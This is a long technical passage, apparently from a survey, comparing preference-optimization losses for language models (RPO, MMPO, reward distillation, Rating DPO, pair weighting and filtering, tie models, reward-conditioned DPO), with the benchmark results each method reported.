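RPO needs a score for each response. For most pairs, NVIDIA took the scores from its own reward model, which also decided which response was preferred. If Δ is the difference between the two scores, the target gap is ηΔ, where η converts the scores into the units of z. (Here η is a scale factor, not the share of annotators it stood for earlier.)

The loss compares z with its target after turning both into probabilities. The trained model's implicit rewards give the preferred response a σ(z) chance of winning, and the scores give it a chance of p = σ(ηΔ). The loss is

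$$p\log\frac{p}{\sigma(z)}+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-\sigma(z)}$$

This is the KL divergence between two biased coins, one that lands heads with probability p and the other with probability σ(z). It is zero when the two probabilities match and positive otherwise.

The terms that contain only p stay constant during training. Without them, the loss is −p log σ(z) − (1 − p) log σ(−z), which is the average DPO loss for a pair judged by many annotators, a share p of whom chose the preferred response. Preference datasets lack these repeated labels, so RPO instead uses the split of votes predicted from the scores.

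The slope of the loss with respect to z is σ(z) − p. The table shows the negative of this slope, p − σ(z), for the running example with η = 1. This is how hard each pair pushes z upward, so a negative number means that training pulls z back down.

| Current z | DPO, either pair | RPO, close pair (Δ = 0.5) | RPO, clear pair (Δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.33 |
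| 3 | 0.047 | −0.33 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | −0.38 | −0.045 |

When half the pairs in a batch are close, those pairs supply about 21% of the initial push under RPO, 50% under DPO, and 40% with margins equal to the true gaps. RPO's push on each pair falls to zero at the pair's target and reverses beyond it. If the close pair overshoots to z = 3, RPO pushes it back about seven times as hard as DPO would push it forward.

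The correction for overshooting is much weaker for clear pairs. However far z overshoots, the pull back on the clear pair never exceeds 1 − p, or 0.047, because the probabilities of winning differ little between 95% and 99.8%. The preferred response can still lose probability as z moves toward the target.

### Three rounds on Nemotron-4

NVIDIA started RPO from the model that DPO had produced and also used that model as the reference. It trained on 300,000 pairs, up from 160,000 in the DPO stage, and filtered the preferred responses less strictly. It set η to 1, searched for β between 0.001 and 1, and kept a very small supervised loss on the preferred responses. It then ran two more rounds, each using the previous round's model as the starting point and reference.

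| Stage | MT-Bench | MMLU | GSM8K (school mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After DPO | 7.90 | 78.4 | 88.5 | 67.1 | 61.7 |
| RPO, round 1 | 8.21 | 78.5 | 91.1 | 70.7 | 78.2 |
| RPO, round 2 | 8.31 | 78.6 | 91.8 | 68.3 | 79.9 |
| RPO, round 3 | 8.22 | 78.7 | 92.3 | 73.2 | 79.9 |

Every score ended higher than after DPO, and IFEval rose by 18 points, a very large gain. But the report has no run that continued with DPO on the same 300,000 pairs, so the new data or the extra training could account for much of the improvement. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, later found that plain DPO also kept improving a model over three rounds.

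Changing the reference model also means the target is finite only within a round. Suppose the close pair appears in all three rounds, β stays the same, and z reaches 0.5 each time. Then z is 1.5 relative to the model that started the first round, which equals the target for a single round with β a third as large.

### Soft labels

*Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO; Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2024) reaches the same gradient by changing the labels. DPO in effect assigns the preferred response a probability of 1 of winning. MMPO replaces the 1 with a soft label, σ(γΔ), where γ has the same role as η, and trains on the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

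They tried this on UltraFeedback, with gaps from GPT-4's ratings, and on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), with gaps from the votes that Reddit users gave each answer. These are the MT-Bench scores, out of 10:

| Model and data | Before preference training | DPO | MMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, UltraFeedback | 4.73 | 6.09 | 6.10 |
| Gemma 7B, UltraFeedback | 6.84 | 7.40 | 7.53 |
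| Llama 3 8B, UltraFeedback | not reported | 7.41 | 7.58 |
| Gemma 2B, SHP | 4.73 | 5.13 | 5.57 |
| Gemma 7B, SHP | 6.84 | 6.49 | 7.23 |

The gains on UltraFeedback are small enough to be noise, particularly since Kim and colleagues picked each model's best checkpoint by its score on this same benchmark. The gains on SHP are larger. DPO left the 7B model worse than before preference training, while MMPO improved it. DPO treats a lead of one or two votes as a certain win, although such a lead is weak evidence of which answer is better.

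One SHP pair contains two explanations, scored 142 and 140, of why Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films, was so bad at exterminating humans. The DPO model gave the first a 96% chance of winning, and the MMPO model gave it 69%. At the γ used for the 7B model, the soft label for a two-vote lead is 65%.

One comparison in the MMPO experiments helps separate the effect of measured gaps from the effect of having a finite target, which Amini and colleagues' experiments with margins did not do. Conservative DPO gives every pair the same soft label, such as 90%. With labels of 90% or 80%, the 7B model scored 7.12 on MT-Bench after training on UltraFeedback, below both DPO and MMPO. Apparently a finite target was not enough, and the variation between pairs mattered. However, this result comes from a single model and dataset, and the benchmark is noisy.

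The soft labels also made the 7B model's win probabilities more accurate. On older human preference data that it had not trained on, its confidence differed from its accuracy by 0.097 on average, compared with 0.198 after DPO. In the third pass through UltraFeedback, DPO's average z on held-out pairs rose sharply and its MT-Bench score fell, while MMPO's z stayed moderate and its score rose. However, MMPO's weaker pushes take longer to have an effect, and Kim and colleagues attribute its poor results after the first pass to underfitting.

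### Distilling a reward model

Fisch and colleagues compare z with its target more directly, by squaring the difference. They first train an ordinary reward model r on the preference pairs. They then train the language model on

$$\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)-z\big)^2$$

where z is the implicit reward of $y_1$ minus that of $y_2$. They call this distillation, because the language model learns to reproduce another model's scores. It doesn't matter which response is labeled as better, since swapping them reverses the sign of both gaps and leaves the square unchanged. Unlabeled pairs therefore work too. Developers can compute all the scores once before training, and the reward model can be larger than the language model.

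If the training data covered every possible pair of responses to every prompt, the best model under this loss would be the one that maximizes the reward minus the KL penalty. A dataset with two responses per prompt covers only a tiny fraction of those pairs.

The squared error differs from RPO's KL divergence mainly in how it treats large gaps. With a factor of ½ in front, the initial push on a pair equals its target, which is 0.5 for the close pair and 3 for the clear one. The push on the clear pair is therefore six times as large, compared with 3.7 times under RPO. If the clear pair overshoots to z = 6, the squared error pulls it back with a force of 3, compared with 0.045 under RPO. Holding pairs this strictly to their targets is useful when the scores are accurate. But a single absurd score that puts a gap at 30 would produce an initial push ten times as large as the clear pair's, whereas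 under RPO no pair's initial push can exceed 0.5.

Because a single reward model may be wrong, Fisch and colleagues also propose using several and training for the worst case, which means maximizing the smallest improvement over the reference model that any of them measures. They prove that the solution matches whichever reward model requires the smallest move away from the reference model. If one reward model puts a pair's gap at 0.5 and another puts it at 3, the target is 0.5. In practice, they distill whichever reward model is currently closest to the language model's implicit rewards, and add a KL penalty that keeps the language model near the reference.

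Distillation was tested on summaries of Reddit posts, with one reward model serving as the source of truth. The training pairs were selected so that the longer summary won from 20% to 80% of the time, depending on the training set. The worst-case method used five reward models, trained on subsets with different length biases. When longer summaries won half the time or less, every version of distillation beat DPO and IPO, and the worst-case method generally did best. When they won more than 60% of the time, distilling a single reward model worked best. Adding the KL penalty to DPO without distillation did worse than distillation, so the measured targets seem to have mattered.

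The advantage mostly disappeared on data without an artificial bias. On a dataset of helpful conversations, the version with five reward models beat DPO in 49.7% of comparisons and lost in 46.9%. The version with one reward model won 48.2% of comparisons and lost the same share.

### Treating labels and ratings as two measurements

The Rating DPO loss that Viano and colleagues propose adds the rating gap to the gap learned from labels, so it counts the same quality twice if both measure the same thing. Their maximum-likelihood version avoids this by treating the label and the rating as two noisy measurements of one true gap. It assumes that the label follows the Bradley–Terry model, that the rating gap $\hat\Delta$ equals the true gap plus normally distributed noise with variance V, and that the two are independent once the pair is fixed. Multiplying their probabilities, taking the negative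 log and substituting z for the true gap gives

$$-\log\sigma(z)+\frac{(\hat\Delta-z)^2}{2V}$$

The first term is the DPO loss and the second is the distillation loss. V expresses distrust of the ratings. With one label in favor of the better response and accurate ratings, the best values of z are:

| V | Close pair (Δ = 0.5) | Clear pair (Δ = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 3.05 |
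| 100 | 3.5 | 4.3 |

As V grows, the ratings lose influence and both values rise toward DPO's infinite target. If many annotators judged each pair and followed the Bradley–Terry model, the best z would equal the true gap for any V.

Viano and colleagues used V = 0.01 in their main experiments. At that setting, the rating term initially pushes the close pair with a force of 50 and the label term with a force of 0.5, so the method is almost pure distillation. It still beat distillation on average in their tests. However, the labels may not explain the difference, because distillation needed a learning rate a tenth of the usual value to get good results.

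The main advantage of the sum is that it works when some ratings are missing, since the second term can be left out for those pairs. A Mistral model trained with ratings for only half the pairs still did better than one trained with DPO. With all the ratings, the method scored highest of those tested on AlpacaEval for two of three base models, but its results were less consistent than those of the original Rating DPO. The method also assumes normal noise, which is a rough approximation for ratings on a short scale of whole or half points.

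### DPO as an infinite target

Sun and colleagues generalized RPO into a framework in which a loss consists of a target for z and a way of measuring the distance to it. DPO is the case in which the target is infinite, as if every preferred response were infinitely better than its rival. Then p = 1, the second term of RPO's loss vanishes, and the first becomes DPO's loss, −log σ(z).

The table applies the framework to the running example, with scores in Bradley–Terry units. It adds MMPO and the maximum-likelihood Rating DPO loss to the original list.

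| Loss | Distance | Target, close pair | Target, clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | KL divergence | ∞ | ∞ |
| Conservative DPO, 90% labels | KL divergence | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| IPO, τ = β | Squared error | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| RPO, η = 1 | KL divergence | 0.5 | 3 |
| MMPO, γ = 1 | KL divergence | 0.5 | 3 |
| Reward distillation | Squared error | 0.5 | 3 |
| Maximum-likelihood Rating DPO, V = 0.01 | Squared error plus DPO loss | 0.50 | 3.00 |

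SimPO fits the framework only when its margin is zero. The framework also extends to more than two responses per prompt and to online training, where the model generates the responses as it trains. If the squared error then compares each response with the average of the others, the gradient is the same as in REINFORCE leave-one-out, an established reinforcement learning algorithm.

### Setting the scale

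The running example assumes that scores are in Bradley–Terry units, which they rarely are. If a pair reaches its target, training has shifted the log ratio of the two responses' probabilities by ηΔ/β. Doubling η or halving β therefore doubles this shift. With the squared error, the two changes are equivalent apart from the overall size of the loss, so Sun and colleagues fixed η at 1 and tuned only β.

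With the KL divergence, η also controls how differently training treats close and clear pairs.

| η | p, close pair | p, clear pair | Initial push, close pair | Initial push, clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.012 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

If η is too large, both probabilities are close to 1 and RPO behaves almost like DPO, at least until z becomes large. If η is too small, the targets are so low that the model hardly moves from the reference. Lowering β in proportion restores the end point. The loss then behaves like a squared error, and the clear pair's gradient is about six times as large as the close pair's.

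The right value depends on where the scores come from. Sun and colleagues searched for η between 1 and 100, using the same reward model for which NVIDIA had set η to 1. For the 7B model, Kim and colleagues chose γ = 1.1 for UltraFeedback and 0.3 for SHP. With UltraFeedback's value, a two-vote lead on SHP would have meant a 90% chance of winning instead of 65%.

Vote counts also show why the choice of distance matters. In the quarter of SHP pairs with the largest gaps, the lead ranges from 27 votes to 43,000. At γ = 0.3, even a lead of 27 gives a target probability above 99.9%, so the KL divergence treats all these pairs as near-certain wins. A squared error on the vote leads would let a few popular answers dominate training.

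Viano and colleagues report that RPO is difficult to tune and attribute this to a lack of smoothness in its loss. But the KL loss above is smooth in z, and its slope always lies between −1 and 1. The difficulty seems more likely to arise because the scores and z are in different units.

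## Should close pairs count for less, for more, or not at all?

Margins and targets change how far a loss pushes the two responses in a pair apart. A simpler approach is to keep the DPO loss and change how much each pair counts, either by multiplying its loss by a weight or by leaving the pair out. Some researchers discount or discard close pairs because their labels are noisy, while others give them extra weight because they are hard and the model supposedly learns more from them.

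Changing a pair's weight can do less than changing its target. If the pair has one label, any positive weight leaves the minimum of the loss at z = ∞. If it has many labels, and the weight is the same whichever response wins, the minimum stays at z = Δ. The weight only changes how fast z approaches the minimum and how much the pair influences the parameters it shares with other pairs.

### Leaving close pairs out

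In the running example, a single label on the close pair favors the worse response 38% of the time, so dropping the pair seems to lose little. The Llama 3 and Qwen2 teams both selected for large gaps. Chen and colleagues report that the Llama 3 team kept only pairs whose winner was labeled "better" or "significantly better", while the Qwen2 team had a reward model pick the best and worst samples. Neither choice tests what close pairs do. Chen and colleagues consider such selection wasteful because it discards judgments that were expensive to collect.

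Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), an iterative relative of DPO, gives a more formal reason to drop close pairs. Its goal is a model that no rival would beat more than half the time. In theory, its loss has a target probability for each pair, as RPO's does, but in practice it uses the DPO loss, which amounts to setting every target to 1. That approximation is fair for the clear pair, whose true probability is 95%, but poor for the close pair, at 62%. DNO therefore keeps only pairs with a large difference in score.

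Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, tested how large the difference should be. In each of three rounds, they sampled responses from a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters and added one from GPT-4o. GPT-4o then scored the responses from 0 to 6. The team varied the minimum gap between the two responses in a pair:

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average score of dispreferred responses | AlpacaEval 2 win rate against GPT-4o, corrected for length |
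|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
| 4 | 13,575 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Raising the minimum gap from one to five removed almost 99% of the pairs and hardly changed the result. Most of the pairs in the first row probably differed by only one point, so these close pairs seem not to have helped or hurt much. The average score of the preferred responses stayed between 5.8 and 6.0, so the sweep mainly changed the dispreferred responses. The result fits Pan and colleagues' finding that the gap matters little when the preferred responses stay the same.

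However, each row comes from a single run. The sweep also had no unfiltered control, since even the lowest minimum excluded ties, so it can't show whether filtering beats using every pair. Tsai and colleagues note that DNO's inventors found filtering better in their own comparison. The number of training updates and the share of pairs won by GPT-4o's responses also changed from row to row. GPT-4o was the judge in both training and the final test, which may have favored models that imitate it. The theoretical argument for filtering is also weaker than it looks, because a large gap on a judge's scale isn't necessarily a large gap in the reward that DNO's theory uses.

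### Giving close pairs less weight

A weight can discount close pairs without removing them. Omni-DPO, the method that Peng and colleagues propose, multiplies each pair's loss by

$$w_{\text{qual}}=\sigma\big(\eta\,(S_w-S_l)\big)$$

where $S_w$ and $S_l$ are external scores for the preferred and dispreferred responses and η sets the scale. If η = 1 and the scores are in Bradley–Terry units, the close pair gets a weight of 0.62 and the clear pair 0.95. This is a mild discount. Even an exact tie keeps a weight of 0.5, so no pair can count more than twice as much as a tie on this account.

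At the first step, the close and clear pairs have the same relative weights as they would with margins equal to their true gaps. With margins, the ratio of the weights grows as z increases, but here it stays at about 1.5 for pairs with equal z.

Peng and colleagues trained two versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, one starting from a base model and one from a model that already followed instructions. Removing the quality weight lowered the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 23.8% to 19.7% for the first and from 47.2% to 44.7% for the second. The quality weight seems to help, although the method has several other parts that may interact with it.

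### Giving close pairs more weight

There is also a good statistical argument for counting close pairs more. We learn most about the size of a gap from a label whose outcome is hard to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if the better response wins with probability p, one label has Fisher information p(1 − p), a standard measure of how precisely we can estimate the gap from it. This is 0.235 for the close pair and 0.045 for the clear one, so a label on the close pair is about five times as informative. Similarly, we learn little about a chess player's exact rating from games against beginners.

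But following the label on a close pair raises the expected reward very little, even when the label helps measure the gap precisely. The extra information is also useful only if the model pools many similar pairs instead of fitting each one separately.

Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, proposes a loss that strengthens close pairs and weakens clear ones. The method, MADPO, first trains a reward model on the preference data. Let h be the reward model's score for the labeled winner minus its score for the labeled loser. MADPO then multiplies the pair's DPO loss by

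$$w=\frac{\sigma(c\,h)}{\sigma(h)},\qquad c=c_{\min}+\frac{c_{\max}-c_{\min}}{1+\frac{c_{\max}-1}{1-c_{\min}}\,e^{\lambda(|h|-\tau)}}$$

The coefficient c is near its maximum when the reward model's gap is small, equals 1 when the gap is τ, and falls toward its minimum beyond that. λ sets how sharply c changes. For a gap smaller than τ, if the reward model is right and many annotators label the pair, the loss is lowest at z = cΔ instead of z = Δ.

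Suppose c = 4 for the close pair. Of every 100 labels, the 62 that favor the better response each get a weight of 1.42, and the 38 that favor the worse one each get 0.32. The weighted labels split 88 to 12, which matches a gap of 2, four times the true one. So MADPO gives extra weight to close-pair labels that agree with the reward model and less weight to those that contradict it, rather than simply making close pairs count for more.

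When the label and the reward model agree, h is positive, so σ(ch) is at least one half and the weight can't fall below one half. Clear pairs therefore lose less weight than Rho suggests in saying that a minimum coefficient near zero would make the model almost entirely ignore obvious preferences. When a label contradicts a large gap, with h at or below −τ, MADPO sets the weight to 1, because the formula would otherwise give such labels enormous weights. Rho tested this rule by reversing the labels of 30% of the training pairs, chosen from those with large gaps. The gradients stayed as stable as DPO's, whereas without the rule they grew by orders of magnitude.

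Rho trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to summarize Reddit posts and compared the methods on 1,000 held-out examples. A judge model compared each pair of summaries in both orders, and a win counted only if both verdicts agreed. MADPO's wins exceeded its losses against DPO by 31 to 35 percentage points, depending on the sampling temperature. Its lead over β-DPO, an earlier method that adjusts β for each batch, was only 2 to 11 points.

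Rho also tested the two halves of the method separately against the model from before preference training:

| Version | Wins minus losses |
|---|---|
| DPO | 42 to 45 points |
| Weakening large gaps only | 48 to 52 points |
| Strengthening small gaps only | 80 to 83 points |

Rho concludes that learning aggressively from subtle preferences matters most. The gain may instead have come from discounting labels that the reward model contradicts. Testing a higher weight for close pairs, regardless of which response was labeled better, would help separate the two explanations. It is also unclear how small the "small" gaps were. In the test with reversed labels, τ was 7, and under the Bradley–Terry model a gap of 7 gives the higher-scored response a 99.9% chance of winning. At that setting, even the clear pair in the running example counts as hard. The results cover one task and one model family.

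### A small score gap is not a small model gap

The word "hard" has two meanings in this literature. A pair can be hard because an external scorer gives the two responses similar scores, so Δ is small. It can also be hard because a language model hasn't learned to separate them, so z is small or negative. For a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit, Δ is large but z may stay small. Peng and colleagues compared the two gaps across their training data and found that they often disagreed.

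Omni-DPO uses both. Its second weight depends on the model's progress and not on the external scores:

$$w_{\text{perf}}=\big[1-\sigma(\beta a_w-\beta a_l-\tau_{\text{ref}})\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here $a_w$ and $a_l$ are the trained model's average log probabilities per token for the preferred and rejected responses. With γ = 3 and $\tau_{\text{ref}}$ = 0.8, the weight is 0.33 when $\beta a_w$ equals $\beta a_l$ and 0.001 when $\beta a_w$ is larger by 3. The idea comes from focal loss, which computer-vision researchers developed to stop easy examples from dominating training. Combining the two weights gives priority to pairs with clearly different scores that the model has not yet learned, such as the pair containing the solution with one wrong digit.

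Removing this second weight lowered the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 23.8% to 22.1% for the model trained from a base model, and from 47.2% to 44.2% for the other model. So Omni-DPO gives less weight to pairs that are close in quality and more to pairs that are close according to the model, and each weight seems to help.

*FocalPO* (2025) proposes the opposite treatment of the model's gap. With p = σ(z), it replaces the DPO loss −log p with −p^γ log p, which puts more emphasis on pairs the model already ranks correctly. If γ = 1, the gradient reverses when p is below 37%, so training pushes the model further from the pair's label. With a smaller γ, the reversal happens only at a lower p. This could help if most pairs the model gets wrong have bad labels, but hurt if they are the ones it most needs to learn.

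Two studies that select pairs by the model's gap also reach opposite conclusions. In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) drop the pairs with the smallest z. They identify these pairs by their DPO loss, which is high when z is small or negative. To compute it, they split the training set in half, trained a model with DPO on each half, and measured its loss on the other half. They repeated this three times with different splits and averaged the losses. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the pairs with the lowest average loss, in order from lowest to highest.

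On UltraFeedback, they kept only the easiest half of the pairs. The length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 were 27.1% for a Mistral model and 24.9% for a Llama 3 model, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO. The size of the lead is somewhat uncertain because the DPO scores came from the SimPO paper and the team chose to keep half the data after testing on the same benchmark's prompts. But their own runs on four models also did better without the hard half. Shuffling the easy pairs made little difference, so the gain came from the selection, not the order.

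By contrast, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, keep only the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit reward gap z. They argue that, among pairs with z ≥ 0, the gradient weight βσ(−z) is largest at z = 0, where the model is also most uncertain.

The argument doesn't quite fit the method. Qi and colleagues computed z with a separate model that had already gone through preference training, but the model they then trained started with z = 0 for every pair, so all pairs began with the same weight. Tsai and colleagues point this out about their own runs. The selection rule also ranks pairs by z rather than by its distance from zero, so the most negative values come first. If the selecting model disagrees with the labels on at least a tenth of the pairs, it disagrees with the label on every selected pair. These pairs aren't necessarily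 close by either measure.

The selected pairs nevertheless worked well. Qi and colleagues also tried a random tenth of each dataset and a tenth chosen by Gao and colleagues' method. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 after DPO on a Llama 3.1 model with eight billion parameters:

| Dataset | 10% with smallest z | Random 10% | 10% chosen by Selective DPO | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
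| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

The smallest-z pairs beat random ones by about one point on every dataset. With 805 test prompts, the difference on any one dataset could easily be noise, but it went the same way each time. Training on a random tenth of the pairs came close to training on all of them for three datasets and did better on Skywork, so much of the saving in data didn't depend on choosing hard pairs.

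The methods so far differ both in which gap they use and in what they do when it is small:

| Method | Source of the gap | Treatment of pairs with a small gap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3's selection rule | Preference labels | Drop |
| DNO | Judge model's scores | Drop |
| Omni-DPO, quality weight | External scores | Less weight |
| MADPO | Reward model's scores | More weight if the label agrees |
| Omni-DPO, performance weight | Model in training | More weight |
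| *FocalPO* | Model in training | Less weight |
| Selective DPO | Models trained on half the data | Drop |
| Method of Qi and colleagues | Separate, already trained model | Keep only these |

β-DPO shows how easily the two gaps become confused. Rho cites it as evidence that pairs with a small reward gap need a small β. But in Rho's own description, β-DPO sets β from the average gap of the model in training, whereas MADPO uses the scores of a separate reward model.

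### Treating a tie as a tie

Dropping a close pair discards the fact that the responses are about equally good. Chen and colleagues keep this information by labeling such pairs as ties. They tried two extensions of the Bradley–Terry model that statisticians developed for paired comparisons.

The Rao–Kupper model assumes that a judge can't see differences smaller than a threshold α. If z is the implicit reward gap, the preferred response wins with probability σ(z − α), the other wins with probability σ(−z − α), and otherwise they tie. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, or about 1.1, so that two equal responses tie half the time. A gap of 0.5 gives a 35% chance of a win, 48% of a tie and 17% of a loss. For a gap of 3, the chances are 87%, 11% and 2%. The Davidson model instead makes the probability of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities.

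In the resulting losses, DPO-RK and DPO-D, a tied pair has a finite target of z = 0. At z = 3, DPO-RK pulls a tied pair back with a force of 0.85, whereas DPO would keep pushing it upward with a force of 0.047. For a pair with a winner, the DPO-RK loss is −log σ(z − α), the same as DPO with a constant margin, and its minimum is still at infinity. The method therefore distinguishes only two levels of gap, tied and not tied, so a pair with a true gap of 0.5 and a single label gets a target of either zero or infinity.

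These losses avoided the decline that tied pairs caused in ordinary DPO. Models trained with them on both clear and tied pairs reached about the same best scores as models trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, while staying closer to the reference model.

The models also became better at recognizing ties. Chen and colleagues used the values of z to classify held-out Chinese–English pairs as clear or tied, applying the Rao–Kupper formula to models trained with β = 0.1:

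| Training | Correct on clear pairs | Correct on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, clear pairs only | 87.1% | 33.1% |
| DPO, clear and tied pairs | 72.0% | 62.1% |
| DPO-RK, clear and tied pairs | 74.5% | 71.7% |

Modeling ties also reduced the standard deviation of z on tied pairs, from 13.2 for DPO trained only on clear pairs to 1.3 for DPO-RK.

Chen and colleagues also use both kinds of gap. For translation, they counted a pair as a tie if its responses had nearly equal scores on an automatic quality metric. They had no such scores for summarization, so they trained a DPO model on all the data and counted the pair with the smallest z for each prompt as a tie. Removing these ties, about 14,000 pairs or 15% of the data, improved DPO's summaries. This result agrees with Gao and colleagues and counts against the rule Qi and colleagues propose, at least on this dataset.

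### What might reconcile the results

Label noise is one likely reason for the disagreement. If annotators or judges can reliably detect small differences, close pairs teach the model distinctions that clear pairs don't. Otherwise, giving close pairs extra weight mostly amplifies random labeling errors. Gao and colleagues tested for mislabeling by reversing the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs, which did not improve the results. This suggests that most of those labels were right, but it doesn't rule out noise, because if 38% of them had been wrong, reversing every label would have raised that share to 62%.

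Whether to drop close pairs also depends on how much data is available. A developer who can easily sample new responses loses little by dropping close pairs, as in the DNO experiment, where training on 1,815 pairs worked about as well as training on 148,764. But if the set of human labels is fixed, dropping half the pairs may remove topics or skills that the rest don't cover.

How well a selection method performs can also depend on the share of pairs it keeps. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few easy pairs hurt performance, and they kept 50% of UltraFeedback. Qi and colleagues tested the same method at 10%, where it did worse than random choice. Both results can be true because the easiest tenth may teach the model almost nothing new, even if the hardest pairs are harmful.

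Stronger models may be able to use harder pairs. Gao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs, adding pairs from easiest to hardest. The share of the data that gave the best results rose from 64% for the three-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Size alone can't explain why Qi and colleagues got a different result, since both teams trained models with about eight billion parameters. But the teams used different models to rank the pairs, which also matters. When Gao and colleagues used a three-billion-parameter model to rank pairs for a seven-billion-parameter one, the larger model did slightly worse than with its own ranking.

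## Is the gap enough, or must training know how good each response is?

A pair of responses scored 9 and 8 has the same quality gap as a pair scored 2 and 1, but a developer would be happy for the model to write either response in the first pair and neither in the second. Margins, target gaps and gap-based weights depend only on the difference between the scores, so they treat the two pairs alike.

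The missing information is in β log Z(x), the term that cancels out of DPO's derivation. A response's reward equals its implicit reward plus this term, so the best model gives a response more probability than the reference model does if its reward is above β log Z(x), and less if its reward is below. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's responses, so the threshold depends on how good those responses are, with extra weight on the best of them.

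Suppose nearly everything the reference model writes has a reward of 5, in Bradley–Terry units, and β = 1. The best model would then make a rare response with a reward of 9 about 55 times as probable as it was under the reference model, and one with a reward of 8 about 20 times as probable. It would make a response with a reward of 2 about 20 times less probable, and one with a reward of 1 about 55 times less probable. Whether the pair is 9 and 8 or 2 and 1, the ratio between the two probabilities changes by a factor of about 2.7, and a pairwise loss depends only on that factor.

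*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) proves that minimizing the DPO loss can't recover the absolute probabilities of the responses in the data. If a model minimizes the loss, it will still do so after the probability of every response that the data contain for some prompt is halved and the lost probability is moved to responses outside the data.

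A simple way to account for how good each response is would be to filter the data. Morimura, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Filtered Direct Preference Optimization*, have the model write its own response to every prompt before each pass through the data. If a reward model scores that response above the preferred one, they drop the pair. When the model's own responses usually score 5, this keeps the pair scored 9 and 8 and removes the pair scored 2 and 1. They are much more concerned about preferred responses that are poor than about rejected responses that are good. They argue that suppressing one good response does little harm because a language model can write many others, whereas raising a poor response's probability takes probability away from everything else. Their filter therefore doesn't protect the response scored 8, and DPO still lowers its probability.

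### Putting the score in the prompt

Reward-conditioned training, the remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose for both problems, leaves the DPO loss alone and changes the data. It turns each pair into two rows, and each row's prompt includes a goal score. The response whose score matches the goal becomes the preferred one:

| Scores in the original pair | Goal score in the prompt | Preferred | Dispreferred |
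|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and 8 | 9 | Response scored 9 | Response scored 8 |
| 9 and 8 | 8 | Response scored 8 | Response scored 9 |
| 2 and 1 | 2 | Response scored 2 | Response scored 1 |
| 2 and 1 | 1 | Response scored 1 | Response scored 2 |

A response's reward for a goal g is −(g − score)², which is highest when the score equals the goal. The prompt includes an instruction to write a response with a given overall score from 1 to 10, and that score is the goal. After training with ordinary DPO on the doubled dataset, the developer always sets the goal to 10.

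The model now learns to avoid the response scored 8 only when the prompt calls for a 9. It learns to write a response scored 2 that beat a 1 only when the goal is 2, rather than treating that response as good in general. But training still ignores the size of the gap. With a goal of 9, DPO pushes a response scored 8 toward zero probability just as it would a response scored 1, although their goal-based rewards are −1 and −64. (An exact tie is an exception, because it produces two contradictory rows with the same goal, so the best z is zero.) The model must also extrapolate from lower-scored responses to write a 10, since few training responses score that high.

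Zhang and colleagues tested the method on UltraFeedback with five models that already followed instructions. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model | Before | DPO | DPO with goal scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 19.7% | 18.8% | 26.0% |
| Qwen2, 7 billion | 20.9% | 21.5% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 24.8% | 28.7% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 49.2% | 50.7% | 59.3% |
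| Gemma 2, after earlier preference training | 55.6% | 52.8% | 61.0% |

Some of the models also wrote much longer responses, and a correction for length may not remove all of the advantage this gives them. But Qwen2's responses stayed the same length, and it gained the most over DPO. On six academic tests, the average score was 0.5 to 0.9 points above DPO's for four models and 0.3 points below it for Mistral.

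Relabeling doubles the number of rows, so the gains could come from more training alone. To check, the team relabeled only half of the pairs and discarded the rest, which kept the number of rows the same as for DPO. Qwen2 still reached 29.6%, so doubling explains little of its gain. Gemma 2, however, reached 53.1%, only 2.4 points above DPO, compared with 8.6 points for the full method. Because this version also used half as many prompts, the test can't show whether Gemma 2's smaller gain came from having fewer rows or less varied ones.

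Another test avoids the problem. The team sampled responses from a Llama 3 model, ranked them with a reward model and added only the preferred response's score to each prompt, with no reversed rows. Apart from the added scores, the prompts, pairs and number of rows were the same as for DPO, but the win rate rose from 42.3% to 48.7%. With a much weaker reward model, it rose from 41.8% to 44.7%, and adding the reversed rows raised it to 48.2%.

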